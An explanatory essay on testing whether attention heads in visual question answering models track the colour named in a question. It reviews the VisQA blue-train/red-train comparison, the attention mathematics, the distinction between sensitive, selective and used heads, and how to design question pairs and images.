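# Testing whether attention heads in visual question answering models track the attribute named in the question

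## What an attention head does, and what it would mean for it to track an attribute

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image. For example, a model might receive a photograph of a station and the question "Is the train blue?", and return "yes" or "no". Researchers use the task to test whether a model can combine information from the image and the question. One practical use is helping people with impaired sight.

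If a model correctly answers "Is the train blue?", that is weak evidence that it located the train and checked its colour. In *VisQA*, Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that may have learned to answer "yellow" for a banana whatever the picture shows, because "yellow" is usually right. This is one reason to look inside the model. If a researcher changes "Is the train blue?" to "Is the train red?" without changing the image, every difference in the model's internal numbers comes from that one word. Jaunet and colleagues made this comparison and interpreted one such difference as a match between the colour word and objects of that colour. How strong a claim this is depends on what an attention head computes and what it would mean for a head to "track" a colour.

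### Queries, keys and values

The models are transformers, a kind of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each word and each piece of the image by a vector called its hidden state, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel and move information from one position to another.

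A head multiplies every hidden state by three matrices of learned numbers. This yields three new vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The query of position *i* and the key of position *j* together fix how strongly *i* reads from *j*, and the value of *j* is the information that *i* receives. The weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

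where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product is the matching score. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would make training difficult. The rest of the formula is the softmax function: take the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, then divide by the total over all positions that *i* can read. Since the same total sits under every weight in the row, the row sums to 1. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, and the weights come out at 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

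Each weight is therefore a share of a fixed total. If "red" matches an object less well than "blue" did, the weight on the colour word falls and the weights on "train", "is" and the question mark rise, even though their scores haven't changed. A rise in an attention map doesn't necessarily mean that the position's score has risen.

The head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

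$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Another learned matrix transforms this sum, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state at *i*. An attention map shows only the weights α, so it can show a large weight on a position that adds almost nothing to the sum because its value vector v is close to zero.

Queries are usually described as carrying what a position is looking for, and keys as carrying what each position has. Experiments on at least one current model support this description. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, a strip of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They ran the model on two different images with two different questions and copied parts of the first run into the second, a method called activation patching. When they copied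 the queries of eight heads at the shape word, the model answered with the letter that the second image showed inside the shape named in the first question, in 81.0% of cases. When they copied the image keys that eight heads read, the model selected the panel where the first image had held the requested shape, in 83.1% of cases. The task is artificial, with one shape per panel and no overlap, but within it the request affected the answer through the queries, and the layout of the image affected it through the keys.

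### Which side divides its attention

The softmax runs over keys, so it matters a good deal whether the objects or the words supply the queries. Take an invented image with three objects (a blue train, a blue sky and a red bus) and only the two words "train" and "blue". Suppose that the blue train scores 2 with both words, the sky scores 0 with "train" and 2 with "blue", and the bus scores 1 with "train" and 0 with "blue". The same six scores give two different sets of weights:

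| | Objects as queries: weight on "train" | Objects as queries: weight on "blue" | Words as queries: weight from "train" | Words as queries: weight from "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue train | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Blue sky | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Red bus | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

With objects as queries, each object divides its attention among the words. The sky puts 0.88 on "blue" and the train only 0.50, although both match the word equally well, because the train matches "train" too. Nothing makes the objects compete with one another: all three could put 0.9 on "blue" at once. With words as queries, each word divides its attention among the objects, and the train and the sky draw level at 0.47. Now the objects do compete. Crop the sky out of the picture and the train's share of "blue" jumps from 0.47 to 0.88 without any change to the train. (In a real model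 each direction has its own learned matrices, so the scores would differ as well. The example holds them fixed to isolate the softmax.)

Information flows towards the queries. When objects are the queries, the head copies information about the words into the objects' hidden states, and the reverse when words are the queries. The published labels are easy to read backwards. *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues) uses "lv" ("language to vision") for a head that takes its queries from the image and its keys and values from the question. The head in the train comparison is an "lv" head, so it distributes each object's attention over the words.

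### Region-based models and vision-language models

The evidence comes from two kinds of model. In the older, region-based kind, a separate object detector first turns the image into a list of boxes. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) keeps 36 detected objects per image and represents each by a vector that combines its appearance with the coordinates of its box. Nine layers process the words alone, five process the objects alone, and five more pass information between the two in both directions. The model then produces its answer from an extra position placed before the first word. Jaunet et al. and Kervadec et al. worked mostly with a reduced version that has 4 heads per layer instead of 12.

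Maps from such a model are easy to read because every row or column on the image side is a labeled box. But an object the detector misses has no row or column, so no test of attention can find a match with it. Jaunet and colleagues describe a photograph of a knife for which the detector produced no suitable box. The model answered a question about the knife's position wrongly, and they found no head that linked the word "knife" to the right object.

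In current vision-language models (VLMs), a vision encoder divides the image into small squares, or patches, without using a detector, and the model places the resulting vectors in one sequence with the words. In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The image area each token covers varies by model. LLaVA, which Yu and Ananiadou (2024) study in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, receives a grid of 24 × 24 patches. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 merges more, pooling 4,096 patches into 256 tokens, so one token covers a square 56 pixels wide in an 896 × 896 pixel image (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A red signal lamp beside a blue carriage can easily end up in the same token as the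 carriage.

When patches and words are in one sequence, each row of an attention map sums to 1 over both, so the weight on the train's patches can drop just because the text gets more.

The second comes from causal masking. Generative language models prevent a position from reading anything after it. Vaswani and colleagues do this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero. If the image comes before the question, as it usually does, no patch can read any word of the question, so an "lv" map of the kind in the train comparison has no direct counterpart. The colour word, or a position after it, can still divide its attention over the patches. This helps the experimenter somewhat, because the patches have identical hidden states, and therefore identical keys, for "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?". Any change in how a later position ranks the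 patches must come from that position's query. Word order also starts to matter, since the position of "blue" can read "train" in "Is the train blue?" but not in "Is there a blue train?".

Some of the newest models do not have a softmax attention map in every layer. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as having three linear-attention layers, which keep their associations in a running memory, for every full-attention layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports the same ratio. At that ratio, eight of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B have heads with an attention map to inspect.

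### Naming a value and asking for a type

Colour is an attribute type, and blue is one of its values. The question "Is the train blue?" names a value, while "What colour is the train?" names only the type and leaves the model to supply the value. We should therefore have different expectations about the attention map for each question.

In an image of a blue train and a red train side by side, "Where does the blue train stop?" and "Where does the red train stop?" are about different objects, so a head that helps to find the object should shift its attention when the colour word changes. "What colour is the left-hand train?" and "What size is the left-hand train?" are about the same object, so a head that finds it should produce much the same attention map for both, and an unchanged map is not a failure. The difference between colour and size must appear instead in the information the head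 copies or in what later layers do with it.

Yu and Ananiadou found roughly this arrangement in LLaVA. They asked "What is the color of the dog?", and similar questions about other animals, with photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and examined the heads that contributed most to the answer. The match between query and key depended on the animal. When they put a different animal in the question, total attention on the 20 most important positions fell from 0.807 to 0.564. The values carried the colour. When they translated the value vectors from those positions into words, the correct colour ranked near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.719 (1 would mean always first) against 0.017 for a random colour. They also asked "What is the animal in this picture?" and again found most of the attention, 0.74, on the animal's patches. The 0.807 and 0.74 totals cover different sets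 of positions, so they can't be compared directly, but in both cases most of the attention was on the animal. A researcher who looked only at where these heads attend could easily conclude that they don't use colour.

Attention can also respond to the type, in a looser sense. GQA, the dataset that Kervadec and colleagues used, labels its questions with 54 functions such as "filter color", "verify size" and "choose color". For each head, they counted how many positions it took to account for 90% of the attention. In one cross-modal layer of a model trained on perfect object annotations, the heads concentrated their attention on a few positions for some questions and spread it almost evenly for others. For "choose color" questions, each head settled into one of these two patterns. The count measures only how concentrated the attention is, so two heads could have the same count while attending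 to entirely different words.

The train question could fit either case. If there is only one train in the picture, a model can answer "Is the train blue?" by finding blue things and checking whether one is a train, or by finding the train and checking whether it is blue. The map moves with the colour word in the first procedure, but stays on the train in the second, where the comparison with "blue" happens elsewhere. Both are sensible ways to answer, so even when the question names a value, a map that stays still is evidence against that head tracking the attribute, not against the model's ability to answer.

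### Three meanings of "tracks"

The claim that a head tracks colour can mean three things, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the head is *sensitive*, meaning that its attention map changes when the attribute word changes. For example, in a region-based model with objects as queries, a head A might have every object, including a blue train, a red bus and the grass, put 0.6 of its attention on the last word of the question when that word is "red" and 0.4 when it is "blue". Head A is sensitive, but its attention doesn't depend on the colours in the picture. An observer who looked only at the row for the red bus would still see more weight on "red" than on "blue", and might well conclude that the head was matching the word to the bus's colour. A great many heads will also be at least slightly sensitive, because a new word changes the hidden state at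 its own position and then, through attention, at others.

A head is *selective* if its attention weights link the named value to the objects that have it, across images, values and wordings. In head B, blue objects attend more to "blue" than to "red", red objects do the reverse, and green and yellow objects behave likewise. The pattern holds when the question changes from "Is the train blue?" to "Is there a blue train?". But suppose a researcher makes head B's attention uniform and the answers don't change. Then either another head supplies the colour or the later layers don't use what B copies.

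A selective head is *used* if disturbing it changes the answer in the way its supposed role predicts. In a model where words are the queries, head C normally puts the attention weight of "blue" on the blue train. When a researcher forces that weight onto the red bus, the answer to "Is the train blue?" changes from "yes" to "no", while the answer to "Is there a train?" stays the same. The unchanged answer is equally important, because an intervention that spoils every answer shows only that the model can be broken. Colour may also reach the answer by other routes, and this test does not settle whether head C's map faithfully explains any particular answer.

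The difference between heads B and C matters in practice. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, point out that where a head attends is only correlational evidence, and that showing use requires an intervention. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in twelve ways, each based on attention to the relevant part of the image, and took the top 100 from each ranking. Forcing these heads to attend to one region or another steered the answers no better than doing the same to random heads from the same layers. But when they blocked the heads from the image, two of the twelve sets proved far more necessary than random sets (17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250). Both sets came from rankings that used requests such as "Find the truck." and measured attention from the words in the request. So a high attention score does not establish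 use, and two reasonable tests of use can disagree about the same heads.

Another result from Gandikota and colleagues comes closest to showing that a current VLM uses the outputs of its heads at an attribute word. They copied the outputs of 16 heads at the shape word from one run to another, and in 85.9% of cases the model then answered from the panel selected in the first run. Copying 16 random heads from the same layers did this in at most 0.1% of cases. The same 16 heads also had this effect when the question named a colour instead of a shape. The researchers chose these heads by the effect of the copying and tested them as a group, so the result shows that the group matters but not that any single head's attention map is selective for colour.

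## The blue train and the red train: the observation to be tested

Before transformers existed, researchers were already using attention maps to show which parts of an image a visual question answering model weights most. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid and compressed the whole question into one vector. Their model compared that vector with each of the 196 squares and computed one set of weights over them. It then added the weighted image information to the question vector and repeated the comparison with the sum. For "What is the color of the horns?", the first map highlighted the woman and the second highlighted her head, where the horns were. The model correctly answered "red".

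Yang and colleagues showed six examples of this kind, with more in an appendix, but didn't count how often the maps were this good. They also examined a sample of 100 images on which the model had answered wrongly. In 22 the attention was on the wrong region, and in 42 it was on the right region but the model still answered wrongly. The other 36 had debatable answers or bad labels.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, added a second map, over the words of the question, and computed both maps at three levels (single words, phrases and the whole question). In the examples they chose, the word map gave more weight to phrases such as "what color", and the image map for a question about a bird's colour gave more weight to the bird. They also retrained the model with uniform attention at one level. Doing this at the single-word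 level, where the image maps fell mostly on objects, had the smallest effect, lowering accuracy from 57.0% to 56.8%. Doing it at the whole-question level lowered it by 1.7 points. This shows that the model could do without its word-level maps, but it doesn't prove that the original model made no use of them, because retraining lets the rest of the model compensate.

The closest precedent for the train comparison is *A Focused Dynamic Attention Model for Visual Question Answering* (Ilievski, Yan and Feng, 2016), which put different questions to the same picture. Its model selected different regions for "What type of vehicle is pictured?" and "Does the elephant have tusks?" because it was designed to. It compares each question word with the label of each detected object, using word2vec, a set of word vectors in which related words lie close together, and keeps the objects whose similarity is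 above 0.5. Because this rule matches object names, it selects the frisbee for "What color is the frisbee?" without considering any colour.

The colour questions in these examples name an object and ask what colour it is, so only the object word could guide the attention maps. The train questions name a colour, blue or red, and differ only in that word.

### The comparison in VisQA

Jaunet and colleagues made the comparison with VisQA, an interactive tool for inspecting attention. A user loads a picture, types a question and sees every head as a coloured rectangle. Selecting a rectangle opens that head's attention map. The tool can also store one run and subtract it from the next.

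The model is the reduced LXMERT introduced above. Its hidden states have 128 numbers instead of 768, and Kervadec and colleagues count 26 million parameters instead of 212 million. It has 136 heads: 36 attend within the question, 20 within the image, 20 from words into objects (LV), and 20 from objects into words (VL). The remaining 40 are in the single-modality layers that follow the cross-modal ones. After the model was pretrained on two other image collections, Jaunet and colleagues trained it to answer questions from GQA, whose questions come from templates applied to photographs with annotated objects.

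They typed in "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?" themselves and looked at head LV_1_0. The numbering starts at zero, so this is the first head of the second LV layer. In the difference map, each row is a box and each column a position in the question: a start marker, "is", "the", "train", the colour word, the question mark and an end marker. Brown marks a cell that has a high weight only in the newer run, and dark blue a cell that has a high weight only in the stored one. (The dark blue has nothing to do with the colour of the train.)

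The third row belongs to a blue train. Jaunet and colleagues found that this box put weight on the colour word when the word was "blue" but not when it was "red". They concluded that the head links boxes to the colour word "only if their color matches", and limited the claim to "this case". That limit is appropriate. The example appears in the discussion at the end of their paper to illustrate the compare function, and they write elsewhere that single instances can only suggest hypotheses for statistical tests. They show the weights as colours without giving numbers, and they don't report how the model answered either question.

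They also don't say which of their three versions of the model produced the map. The baseline takes its boxes from an object detector, while the "oracle" takes them from GQA's human annotations. The "oracle transfer" model starts with the oracle's learned weights and continues training on the detector's boxes. Outside experts used this last version in the user study.

The meaning of "matches" depends partly on the model version. Kervadec and colleagues describe the oracle's input in one passage as each object's annotated class and in another as its class and attributes. If the annotations include "blue", an oracle head can link the word to the box by pairing one symbol with another. A head in the other two versions has to find the colour in the detector's description of how the box looks. The label LV_1_0 doesn't identify the version. It also doesn't pick out comparable heads across versions,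 because the heads in a layer have no fixed order. Jaunet and colleagues warn that the same function can appear in different heads in different versions.

### Reading the difference map

In LV_1_0 the objects are the queries, so the blue train's box has its attention divided over the seven positions of the question, with a large share going to "blue". Jaunet and colleagues' caption describes attention as focusing on different objects depending on the colour, which can be read as saying that the question searches the image. That reading is reasonable for the model of Yang and colleagues, where the question was the query and attention was divided over the squares of the picture, but it does not fit LV_1_0.

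The invented weights below follow their description of the head. The difference is the red run minus the blue run.

| Box | Weight on "blue" | Weight on "red" | Difference at the colour word | Difference at the other six positions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue train | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Red signal | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Grey platform | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

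Because the weights in each attention row sum to 1, each row of a difference map sums to zero. A brown cell under "train" in the blue train's row could therefore reflect only weight shifted from the colour word, so it isn't by itself a sign that the head began to detect trains.

The opposite signs in the first two rows are the strongest part of the observation. A head that was only sensitive, like head A above, would shift every row in the same direction. If some boxes favour the colour word when it is "blue" and others when it is "red", as the caption implies, then the change depends on the box as well as the word. The published example therefore shows more than sensitivity in LV_1_0, but one image is far too little to show that the head is selective.

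LV_1_0 copies information from "blue" into the box, but the model answers from the start marker, on the language side, so the copied information can affect the answer only if a later VL head carries it back from the box to the words. In the red run, LV_1_0 copies little from "red" into the same box. If the picture has no red train, the correct answer is "no", and LV_1_0 would contribute to it, if at all, by not marking the train.

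### What one head, one image and one pair leave untested

A single photograph can't separate an object's colour from its other properties. The vector for a box also reflects the kind of object in the box and its position in the picture. A model trained on many questions about blue skies could learn to link sky boxes to "blue" even in a black-and-white photograph. Although the train's row is only one example, it is better evidence than a sky's row would be because trains come in many colours.

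Several rows that favour "blue" might not be much better evidence than one. Object detectors often return more than one box for the same object, so five such rows may come from five boxes around one train.

In the published example, Jaunet and colleagues replaced "blue" only with another colour, which doesn't show whether the head responds specifically to colour. If it responds to "long" or "wooden" in the same way, it is matching descriptions in general to the objects they fit. It might also respond this way to "blue" and "red" but not to "green", or only when the colour word comes at the end of the question.

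LV_1_0 may also only be responding to a colour match that an earlier head has already made, and the difference map would look the same. By the second LV layer, where LV_1_0 is, the hidden state at "blue" has passed through nine language layers, so it can contain information about "train" as well. The hidden state of the box has passed through the first LV layer and may already contain information about the question. Jaunet and colleagues show a head in that earlier layer, LV_0_1, in which a box of shorts attends strongly to the word "shorts", and boxes of a woman, a shirt, a shoe and a leg attend to "person".

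Jaunet and colleagues state that the two questions in such a comparison may differ in only a few words, because otherwise the rows and columns no longer line up. For example, "Is there a blue train?" has one more word than "Is the train blue?", so subtracting column by column would compare "train" with "a" and the question mark with "train". The map could then show large differences that have nothing to do with colour. An unusual colour word can cause the same problem, since the model's tokenizer may split it into several pieces. The original pair of train questions meets the condition, so the subtraction is meaningful, but an aligned map can still change for any of the reasons above.

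Finally, the comparison does not show that the answer depended on the head. Jaunet and colleagues disabled other heads and saw the answers change, but they report no such test for LV_1_0.

### How other heads respond to the type of question

Kervadec and colleagues, some of whom also worked on VisQA, looked for patterns across GQA's validation questions instead of in single pictures. They measured the count mentioned above, the smallest number of positions that hold 90% of a row's attention. They call it the k-number and express it as a percentage of the row's length.

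If a question has seven positions and a box's weights are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the first four add up to 0.88. The box needs five positions to reach the threshold, so its k-number is 5/7, or 71%. A row with 0.95 on a single word needs only one position, or 14%, and an even row needs all seven. Kervadec and colleagues described a whole head by taking the median over rows and questions.

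In the oracle model, some heads were almost always sharp, some were almost always even, and some, called "bimorph", were sharp for certain questions and even for others. How sharp the attention was depended largely on the question's function. Among GQA's 54 functions, most of those that require the model to choose something went with sharp attention, but "choose location" and "verify weather", which concern the whole scene, went with even attention.

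The "choose color" result comes from the third cross-modal layer, whose four heads were all bimorph over the full set of questions. On questions that involved choosing a colour, the first, second and fourth heads became sharp and the third became even. The oracle transfer model showed the same dependence more weakly, and the baseline had little of this variety. Kervadec and colleagues also plotted the functions by the k-numbers of 80 heads in the cross-modal part of each model. Similar functions clustered together for the oracle but were much more mixed for the baseline.

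Their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the four "choose color" heads. In the main text, these heads have objects as queries, like LV_1_0, but in the caption they have words as queries. The caption is probably right, because the paper reports elsewhere that most heads with objects as queries stay close to uniform whatever the function, while heads with words as queries vary strongly with it.

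LV_1_0, which has objects as queries, could still respond sharply to one word despite this finding, because a median hides a minority of rows. Suppose that six of 36 boxes put nearly all their weight on "blue" and the other 30 spread theirs evenly. The median k-number is then 100%, so the head counts as uniform even though it behaves as Jaunet and colleagues describe. They were aware of this problem, and VisQA lets the user replace the median with the minimum, which would be 14% here.

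The analysis by function couldn't have detected the train effect. "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?" both require the model to verify a colour, so they fall under the same function, and the k-number doesn't show which word receives the weight. The "choose color" result is evidence that some heads respond to the kind of operation a question requires, but it leaves open whether any head distinguishes one colour from another. A more obvious place to look for a head that checks the colour of a train is VL_1_0, which reads in the other direction, with words reading from objects. Kervadec and colleagues report that it responded to questions with the functions "verify attr" and "verify color".

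What the wider pattern does affect is how much weight a single striking map should carry. If most LV heads are close to uniform, a sharp one is an exception, and VisQA colours heads by k-number so that its users find the sharp ones first. Jaunet and colleagues don't report how they came to choose LV_1_0. If they looked through many heads, some would fit the colours by luck. Suppose that each of the 20 LV heads shifted its attention up or down at random for each object when the colour word changed, and that the picture held four separate objects, each blue or red. One head would match all four colours with a probability of 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is

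$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 0.72$$

With eight separate objects the chance falls to about 8%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real heads and objects aren't independent. But the chance depends heavily on the number of separate objects and the number of heads inspected, and the published example gives neither.

A colour head is still plausible. *Head pursuit*, a more recent study of text-generating transformers, ranks heads by their relevance to a chosen concept and finds that editing as few as 1% of them can reliably suppress or enhance that concept in the output. But it ranks heads by decoding the activations inside the model, not by where the heads attend, so a head could rank highly for "blue" even if its attention map stayed the same when the colour word in the question changed.

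## Choosing the question pairs and the images

When Jaunet and colleagues changed "blue" to "red" in the question, they may also have changed the correct answer and whether the picture contained the named colour. Any of these three differences could have changed the attention map. A researcher can separate them before running the model by choosing suitable words, questions and pictures.

### The word to swap

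The swap should replace one value with another of the same type, such as "blue" with "red". Replacing "blue" with "long" changes the type as well. Both words should also have the same number of tokens, so that the two maps line up. Running the tokenizer on both questions shows whether the token counts match.

Swapping a colour word can also make the text ungrammatical or implausible. *ColorFoil* (2024) tests models on about 5,000 captions with altered colour words. In one, "an orange and black train" becomes blue and purple, which changes two words and leaves "an" before "blue". In another, brown bears become green, so a model could reject the caption without using the picture. The pair "the blue train" and "the red train" avoids these problems.

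The two words should be about equally common, because a model may handle a rare word badly for reasons unrelated to colour. In *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou swapped colour words in questions for ViLT, an older transformer that works without an object detector. On questions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 29.0% when the new colour was very different from the original but common, and to 22.4% when it was very different and rare. Much of the fall to 29.0% may not be error, because they seem to have scored answers to the changed questions against the original answers. A model that counts six glasses of red wine in a photograph is right to answer 0 when asked about gold wine. The further loss with rare colour names looks more like a real weakness, although it was only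 about two points on their other dataset, VQA-v2.

Vivid colours that are far apart are the safest. ViLT tended to keep its answer when Stoikou and colleagues replaced "gray" or "silver" with a distant colour, but changed it when they replaced "red" or "green". *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) found that more recent models mostly confuse neighbouring hues such as gold and orange. Red, blue and green are therefore sensible choices, and using all three pairings guards against a head that responds to only one of them.

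### The form of the question

If the train is blue, the correct answer is "yes" to "Is the train blue?" and "no" to "Is the train red?". A head that responds to the answer the model is about to give would change its attention map between the two questions even if it did not track colour.

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) changes one element of a GQA question so that the correct answer changes. For example, "Is there a fence near the puddle?" became "Is there a wall near the puddle?" after a check of GQA's annotations showed that the picture had no wall. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 67.2%, while people's fell only from 76.6% to 72.3%. Such pairs are a good test of a model's answers, but testing a head requires pairs in which a word changes and the answer stays the same. GQA's annotations can supply these too.

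Another weakness of yes/no pairs is that models answer the two halves unequally well. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 answered yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 48% of the time when it was "no". About half of such pairs would therefore compare a correct run with a mistaken one. On short-answer questions about the same content, such as "What is the dog lying on?", the model was right 88.6% of the time.

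A "yes" can also be poor evidence that the model has examined the object. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to replace the object named in the question with an unrelated one. Six VLMs still answered that the original object was present in 27% to 63% of cases. These questions were about objects, but the surrounding scene could support a wrong "yes" about a colour in the same way.

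Asking about a neighbouring object allows two questions to name different attributes but have the same answer. For example, a picture might show a cup to the left of a blue box in the upper row and another cup to the left of a red box in the lower row. "What is to the left of the blue box?" and "What is to the left of the red box?" both have the answer "a cup". If the model gives that answer both times and a head's attention map still differs between the questions, the difference can't be due to a change in the answer.

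The drawback is that the model can answer "a cup" without using the colour word, so an attention map that doesn't change between the two questions would be hard to interpret. A second set of pictures solves this. In half of them a cup stands beside the blue box and a plate beside the red one, and in the other half the cup and the plate change places. The two questions in each pair then have different answers, so the model needs the colour word to answer correctly, but over the whole set "cup" goes with "blue" as often as with "red".

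In both versions, each question must refer to something in the picture. ViLT answered "posts" to "What is surrounding the silver fire hydrant?", and gave the same answer when Stoikou and colleagues changed "silver" to "black" or "navy". The answer stayed the same only because the model ignored the colour.

### How the form alone shifts attention

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question's form affects attention when the visual content needed to answer it stays the same. They used 10,000 queries from GQA and 300 from V*, a benchmark of small details in high-resolution pictures, and had GPT-5.1 write each query in three forms: open ("What is the material of the chair?"), yes/no ("Is the chair made of leather?") and multiple-choice. On the GQA queries, Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 19% of its attention inside the box around the relevant object for open questions,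 about 12% for yes/no and 13% for multiple-choice. On V* the share fell by roughly half. Meanwhile, more attention went to attention sinks, which are positions that draw high weight whatever the input and contribute little to the output.

The three forms produced similar attention in the early layers and diverged in about layers 12 to 22. Fan and colleagues also varied the question while keeping the closing instruction (such as "Answer with Yes or No") fixed, and did the reverse. Changing the question moved attention about three times as much as changing the instruction did.

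The shift had a modest effect on the answers. Raising the attention inside the object's box to its open-question level improved accuracy on the GQA queries by about 1.3 points for both yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On V*, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for yes/no questions and 2.9 for multiple-choice ones. Attention to the relevant object fell similarly in four other VLMs. Gemma 3 was a partial exception, because its total attention to the image was sometimes higher for yes/no questions than for open ones.

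Fan and colleagues computed these percentages with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers to estimate how much of the image reaches the generated answer, so they don't describe any single head. The three question forms also differ in content. "Is the chair made of leather?" names a value that the open question leaves out, and some of the yes/no versions deliberately named a wrong value. Poor rewriting probably explains little of the result, since human checkers judged between 92% and 97% of the rewritten questions correct, depending on the conversion.

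Both questions in a pair should have the same form and the same closing instruction. Subtracting the attention map for "What colour is the train?" from the map for "Is the train blue?" would mix the effect of naming a colour with the effect of changing the question's form. For VLMs, the open form is the better default because it leaves more attention on the object, which the colour word can then shift. If the experiment needs a yes/no question, "Is there a cup to the left of the blue box?" lets the answer stay "yes" for both colours.

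### The four-cell design

If the picture shows a blue train and nothing red, "blue" names a colour that is present and "red" names one that is absent, and a model may respond to the absence itself rather than to the colour named. Kim and colleagues found neurons in LLaVA-1.5 that became strongly active at words for things missing from the picture, whatever the word was. When they set 900 of these neurons to zero, accuracy on questions with the answer "no" fell from 48.0% to 41.5%, while zeroing random neurons gave 48.5%. These neurons are in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and not in attention heads. But they add to the hidden state at the colour word, and heads in later layers compute their queries from that state.

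A four-cell design crosses the value named in the question with the value shown in the image:

| | Picture with a blue train | Picture with a red train |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the train blue?" | Match, answer "yes" | No match, answer "no" |
| "Is the train red?" | No match, answer "no" | Match, answer "yes" |

If a head always gives "red" more weight than "blue", its response differs between the rows by the same amount in both columns. If a head responds to red paint whatever the question, its response differs between the columns. Only a head that responds to the combination of word and object separates the two matching cells from the other two, and the interaction contrast measures that separation.

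For this yes/no question, however, the matching cells are exactly the cells with the answer "yes", so a head that tracks the answer will look like one that tracks the match, no matter how many trains and colours the researcher adds. *PARC* (2025), a framework for testing how VLMs respond to altered prompts, uses negation to change the correct answer. Asking "Is the train not blue?" would make "no" the correct answer in the matching cells, but the test would work only if the model handles negation reliably.

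Putting both colours in every picture is a cleaner solution. Each picture below has two trains with a signal beside each of them:

| | Left train blue, right train red | Left train red, right train blue |
|---|---|---|
| "What is beside the blue train?" | The left train matches | The right train matches |
| "What is beside the red train?" | The right train matches | The left train matches |

The answer is "a signal" in all four cells, and the named colour is always present. The left train has the named colour in only two of the four cells, so its position can't explain the difference either. The two pictures should differ only in the colours of the trains, and editing one picture is easier than finding two that meet this condition.

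Existing datasets supply parts of this design. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which introduced VQA-v2, pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. *NaturalBench* (2024) uses two photographs and two questions with alternating answers, as in the first table above, and its strictest score counts a group only if the model answers all four combinations correctly. A model that always says "yes" never passes, and one that guesses at random on yes/no questions passes in one group out of 16 on average. Keeping only the groups with four correct answers is also useful when studying attention maps, because it removes runs in which the model failed at the task.

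*ColorSwap* (2024) is the closest available dataset for testing colour. It has 1,000 examples, each with a caption, a picture, and a version of both with the colours swapped. Human reviewers checked the pictures because image generators often mix up colours. A researcher would still have to turn the captions into questions.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how informative the interaction can be. It compares people's eye movements with a Qwen model's predictions of where people look, both when searching for an object and when viewing freely. It uses 2,413 scenes that did not contain the search target, so the target couldn't attract attention. The average correlation was 0.45 when both person and model were searching and 0.48 when both were viewing freely. It fell to 0.19 when only the model was searching and 0.35 when only the person was. Each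 goal had some effect alone, but whether the two goals matched had a much larger effect. The experiment tested the model's predictions, not its heads, but the comparison works the same way.

### Drawings, photographs and recoloured photographs

Drawn pictures offer the most control. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) placed two or three objects in each image, using six colours and six shapes. They never repeated a colour or shape within an image, so "the red one" can mean only one object. They also aligned the objects with the patch grid, which prevents neighbouring objects from sharing a token.

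The disadvantage of drawings is that a head could behave differently on photographs. In a region-based model, the object detector may also fail to put a box around a drawn shape because it was trained on photographs. Song and colleagues repeated part of their work on 100 COCO photographs with at most four objects each and no two of the same class. It is reasonable to test heads on drawings first too, then confirm the result on photographs.

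Photographs also let a model rely on typical colours, such as the yellow of bananas. NaturalBench gives the example "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", which a model can answer from general knowledge. A blue banana would show whether a head relies on typical colours, because such a head should link it to "yellow", whereas a colour-matching head should link it to "blue".

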